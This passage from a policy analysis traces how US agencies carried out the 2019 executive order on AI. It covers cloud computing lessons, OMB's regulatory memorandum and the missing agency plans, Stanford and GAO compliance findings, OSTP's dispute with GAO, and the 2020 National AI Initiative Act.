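In July 2022, the subcommittee published its follow-up, the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence*. The report repeated the four recommendations but did not mention the task forces. All eight people who wrote the 2020 report also worked on this one, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten the task forces. The subcommittee probably either never set them up or folded their work into something else.

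It did describe a 2021 effort to collect agencies' experiences, along with three meetings that August and September. Internet2, a nonprofit technology group that serves universities, hosted the meetings. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft attended with about ten federal agencies, and they discussed much of what the committee had wanted the task forces to study, including training and ways to work across several clouds.

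Agencies reported that the cloud had given them faster access to specialized chips. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, used it to run large AI training experiments on advanced processors that were hard to buy. NIH had put 36.4 petabytes (36.4 million gigabytes) of genetic data on two commercial clouds, and NOAA had put 10 petabytes of environmental data on three. NIH's STRIDES program, which offers discounts on cloud services, supported more than 2,700 academic and medical institutions.

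Many people had access, but these figures don't measure how much AI research they did with it. A smaller program at the US Geological Survey provides better evidence of use. In about a year it supported 29 AI projects, four of which went into regular operation, including a system that identifies bat species from audio recordings. The subcommittee did not report the savings or the wider evaluation that the Select Committee had asked for in 2020.

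Several of the original obstacles remained. Identity checks still caused delays, few federal employees knew the technology well, and agencies lacked government-wide guidance on which cloud services they could use. Researchers could also accidentally use up a project's credits by choosing the wrong settings, and unpredictable bills were hard to reconcile with federal purchasing rules.

The subcommittee suggested that agencies pool their buying power, explain likely costs to researchers and develop common login systems. Twenty months after the Select Committee's report, a single login and software that worked across clouds were still goals. The subcommittee introduced its findings as progress on the supercomputer directive, but wrote almost entirely about commercial clouds.

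It said the findings would inform plans for a National AI Research Resource, a shared computing and data service that Congress, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, had told the government to study.

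## Regulatory guidance, compliance audits and the order's status, 2020 to 2026

OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI on 17 November 2020, the same day the Select Committee published its cloud report. The two were equally late, but the delay to the guidance did more damage because regulators could not write the plans the order required until they had it.

### OMB's memorandum and the plans it required

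Section 6 of the order set out a sequence of steps:

1. OMB drafts a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI, through regulation or by other means, and how they could lower barriers to its use.
2. The public comments on the draft.
3. OMB issues the final version within 180 days of the order.
4. Within another 180 days, implementing agencies that have regulatory powers review those powers and send OMB a plan for following the memorandum.

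The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, traced these steps in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). OMB released the draft on 13 January 2020, five months after the deadline for the final version. Comments closed on 13 March, and OMB issued the final text, M-21-06, eight months later.

The memorandum concerns AI in the wider economy and leaves out the government's own use of it. Lawrence and colleagues list its ten principles, which fall roughly into three groups:

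- how agencies make rules: public participation, scientific integrity and good information, and coordination with other agencies;
- whether a rule is worth having: risk assessment, benefits and costs, and flexibility;
- what AI systems should be like: worthy of public trust, fair, transparent, and safe and secure.

OMB discouraged new rules. It told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and suggested four alternatives to regulation: sector-specific guidance, pilot programs that waive existing rules, voluntary technical standards, and other voluntary frameworks. This was close to what Kratsios had promised industry in 2018, though agencies still had some room to regulate under the principles on fairness and safety.

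Each agency's plan had to identify:

- the laws that let the agency regulate AI;
- the information about AI that it collected from the companies it regulated;
- any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information;
- the regulatory barriers that outside groups had pointed out, and the most important uses of AI within its powers;
- any regulation of AI that it was planning or considering.

OMB supplied a template, set a deadline of 17 May 2021 and told agencies to post the plans on their websites. It had set this task two weeks after Trump lost the election, and by the deadline Joe Biden was President. Lawrence and colleagues point out that agencies may put less effort into policies they do not expect to last, which could explain some of what followed.

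### What the Stanford researchers could verify

The three Stanford researchers released their assessment as a white paper in December 2022 and as a conference paper in August 2023. It covered the 2019 order, a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government (Executive Order 13960) and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers identified 45 requirements in the three texts and looked for public evidence, available as of November 2022, that each had been carried out.

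| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts come from the paper's appendix because its summary table seems to have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped. The paper's headline finding is that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements could be verified. That is true, but the share was well below 40 percent, at 12 of 45, or about 27 percent. The 2019 order had the highest rate of the three, at 39 percent.

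Even 39 percent may overstate how much of the order agencies carried out. The researchers counted late work as implemented and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear. Of the order's eleven tasks with deadlines, they counted five as implemented, but only NIST's standards plan is known to have been on time. They also counted the supercomputer directive as implemented, partly because a government website listed six computing resources for AI researchers. The list shows that researchers could apply for computer time, but not that agencies gave AI projects more of it.

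The 13 unknowns could instead mean that compliance was higher than the study found. Most are tasks that nobody had to report publicly, such as the Select Committee's recommendations on STEM education, the yearly fellowship plans that agencies owed its co-chairs, and the security plan that officials could classify. An agency could have done this work well and on time without leaving a public record. The researchers acknowledged that their method might underestimate compliance, but argued that the difficulty of checking was itself a failing. For the 2019 order, the study is better evidence of poor transparency than of how much work agencies did.

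### The search for agency plans

The researchers marked only one requirement of the 2019 order as not implemented: the regulators' plans. They could be more confident about this finding because OMB had told agencies to publish the plans. For each of 41 agencies, they looked for a plan at the web address OMB had specified, through Google, on the agency's own search page and in the government's AI.gov library. They found plans from five agencies and none from the other 36, or 88 percent.

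(The study's largest search, of 220 agencies, was for something else: the inventories of AI uses that the 2020 order required. It found that 168 agencies had none. Some may have had no AI to report, but 23 of the 49 agencies already known to use AI had not published an inventory either.)

The five plans varied widely:

| Agency | Contents of its plan |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 11 laws that let it regulate AI, 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and 4 planned regulatory actions |
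| Veterans Affairs | No powers to regulate AI; 14 priority uses and 3 barriers |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | No powers or barriers; a few uses of AI that could help its own work |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | No powers, uses or barriers |
| Energy | "None" in every section |

Only the Department of Health and Human Services identified any legal power to regulate AI. It had a head start because it was already working on an AI strategy and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for medical devices that use AI.

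The 88 percent figure is uncertain because the researchers could not establish which agencies had to write a plan. The duty applied only to implementing agencies with regulatory powers, and there was no public list of them. The researchers asked a member of the Select Committee which agencies were covered but got no answer. They examined the Cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and USAID. This sample included OMB, which wrote the memorandum, and OSTP. Some of the 36 agencies without a plan had probably never needed one.

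### The agencies that OSTP did not tell

OSTP told GAO's auditors that 14 of the 23 major civilian agencies in the audit were implementing agencies: NASA, the NSF and every Cabinet department in the audit except Labor and Housing and Urban Development. The audit did not cover the Defense Department. OSTP said it had designated the agencies with members on the Select Committee. It had never told them, though it said they should have known their status. One agency said it was "likely" an implementing agency, another that it "appears to be" one, and two did not know.

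OSTP's list of 14 agencies provides a check on the Stanford figure. Twelve of the 14 were in the Stanford sample, and three of those twelve (Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs) had published plans by November 2022. Among those twelve, the share without a public plan is 75 percent, not 88 percent. The EPA and USAID had written plans although neither was on OSTP's list.

Using committee membership as the test also fits poorly with the order, which describes implementing agencies by what they do, including regulating AI. The committee began as a group of research funders and White House offices, so its membership was a poor indicator of which agencies regulate. The list left out the EPA and the Department of Labor, both of which regulate businesses.

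Of the 14 agencies, only six told the auditors that they had regulatory powers over AI. These are the agencies that most clearly owed OMB a plan:

| Department | Position in September 2023 | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Had a plan | |
| Justice | Had a plan | |
| Transportation | Plan under review by other agencies | Sent to OMB by July 2025 |
| Agriculture | No plan; said its AI work was mostly internal research | Promised for December 2024; outstanding in July 2025 |
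| Homeland Security | No plan; had set up a working group | Promised for December 2024; outstanding in July 2025 |
| Interior | No plan; short of resources | Promised for December 2024; outstanding in July 2025 |

More than two years after the deadline, two of six departments had complied by this narrower measure, and after four years three had. Homeland Security had intended to build on Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

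The Justice Department's case shows why failing to find an agency's plan is weak evidence that the agency did not do the work. The Stanford researchers found no Justice plan in November 2022, but GAO credited the department with one in September 2023. The department may have written the plan in between, or it may have given it to OMB without posting it.

However, the auditors relied on agencies' own reports to identify the six departments. Sixteen of the 23 agencies reported having no regulatory power over AI, and the auditors treated the requirement as not applicable to them. Commerce was among them, though Lawrence and colleagues had found its missing plan notable because of the department's rulemaking role. If any of the 16 agencies were wrong about their powers, compliance was worse than the table suggests.

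Lawrence and colleagues blamed the poor results mainly on agencies' lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. The audit gives more support to the vague instructions as a cause. Only Interior cited a lack of resources for its missing plan, while several agencies were unsure whether the order's duties applied to them, which OSTP could have clarified by email.

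### OSTP's disagreement with GAO

GAO recommended that OSTP's director send agencies a list of those that had to follow the memorandum. OSTP disagreed, arguing that the 2019 order required it and the Select Committee to determine the implementing agencies but not to inform them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

OSTP was right that section 3 doesn't mention notice. GAO replied that some agencies did not know their status and so could not be sure what the memorandum required of them. It had also cited the federal government's standards for internal control, under which managers should communicate this kind of decision. GAO has the stronger case, because a designation is supposed to change what an agency does, and it cannot do that if the agency never hears about it.

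The recommendation has since become less prominent without being resolved:

- In August 2024, it was one of eight priority recommendations in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to OSTP's director at the time, Arati Prabhakar.
- In June 2025, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) removed its priority status but said that OSTP should still carry it out.
- In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counted ten open recommendations to OSTP. It did not name this one, and the four priorities concerned manufacturing, quantum computing, critical minerals and research security.

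GAO's tracking page lists the recommendation as open, but the entry dates from July 2024, when OSTP had not told GAO of any action.

### What Congress put into law

While agencies were waiting to learn whether the order applied to them, Congress gave federal AI coordination a firmer legal basis by passing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which only Congress can repeal. The act was part of the annual defense authorization law and took effect on 1 January 2021.

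The Act also filled several gaps in the order:

| Matter | 2019 order | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Select Committee | An interagency committee that OSTP creates or designates through the NSTC |
| Support staff | No dedicated office | National AI Initiative Office within OSTP |
| Research plan | Not mentioned | Due within two years, then updated at least every three years |
| Budget | Agencies report their plans to OMB and OSTP | The committee also proposes a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year |
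| Reports to Congress | None | The committee reports on AI spending each year |
| Outside advice | No standing body | National AI Advisory Committee, with members from universities, companies and civil society |

The law also required the NSF to support a network of AI research institutes and NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST released in January 2023. The President's general duty to carry out the initiative expires in January 2031.

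The interagency committee in the Act is almost certainly the Select Committee under another name. The Act requires OSTP's director to co-chair the interagency committee with an official from Commerce, the NSF or the Energy Department, rotating each year. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) gives the same rule for the Select Committee. It also describes the Initiative Office as supporting the Select Committee, and the Act requires that office to support the interagency committee.

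If so, the Act changed the committee considerably. DARPA lost its place as a co-chair, and the NSF now co-chairs only in rotation. The committee gained a formal role in the budget process, although OMB can still reject its proposals, and became legally responsible for the national research plan. If the Biden administration's 2023 plan counts as the one the Act required, the next update is due in 2026, regardless of the White House's priorities.

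The change also affects the order, because the co-chairs determine which agencies implement it and one co-chair can now change every year. A written list of those agencies is therefore more useful than it was in 2019.

### The order and the committee since 2025

The 2019 order outlasted Biden's 2023 order on AI. In September 2025 GAO reported that it remained in effect. The auditors identified 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach, and 13 of them come from the 2019 order:

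- one tells implementing agencies to pursue the order's six objectives;
- five concern research: making AI a priority, budgeting for it, reporting plans, estimating spending by program and working with outside partners;
- four concern access to federal data, models and supercomputers;
- two concern fellowships and the yearly plans for them;
- one tells the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker.

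The council no longer exists, as OSTP told the auditors, but the auditors kept the requirement on the list because the order is still in force. That requirement is the only one of the 13 that falls to the Select Committee, so the committee's continuing work now depends mainly on the 2020 Act.

Ten of the 13 requirements apply only to implementing agencies, so the argument over OSTP's list affects most of what is left of the order, including the duty to make AI a research priority.

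None of the 13 requirements comes from section 6, on regulation and standards, or section 8, on protecting the American advantage in AI. GAO listed only requirements with continuing or future work, and most of the tasks in those sections had a single deadline in 2019 or 2021, so their absence does not mean that the sections were repealed.

Under the rule GAO describes, Kratsios should again be a co-chair of the committee he announced in 2018, because he is OSTP's director. The duties GAO lists for the committee closely match those in its 2018 charter.

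The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee is still the committee's implementation arm. GAO lists its tasks as sharing knowledge about AI among agencies, advising on federal AI policy, coordinating the use of AI in government operations, reporting each year on unclassified AI applications, and using AI in efforts to make the federal workforce more diverse. The second Trump administration is unlikely to have assigned the last task, because in July 2025 it ordered agencies not to buy language models that promote diversity as an "ideological dogma". GAO probably took the list from an older charter, so it is weak evidence of what the subcommittee has been doing since Trump returned to office.

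Much of the newer activity is outside the Select Committee. In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and many of the 94 requirements come from these memoranda. One memorandum required OMB to convene a council of agencies' chief AI officers to coordinate that work. The Select Committee is now one of ten groups that GAO counts as overseeing or advising on federal AI, and it still focuses mainly on research.
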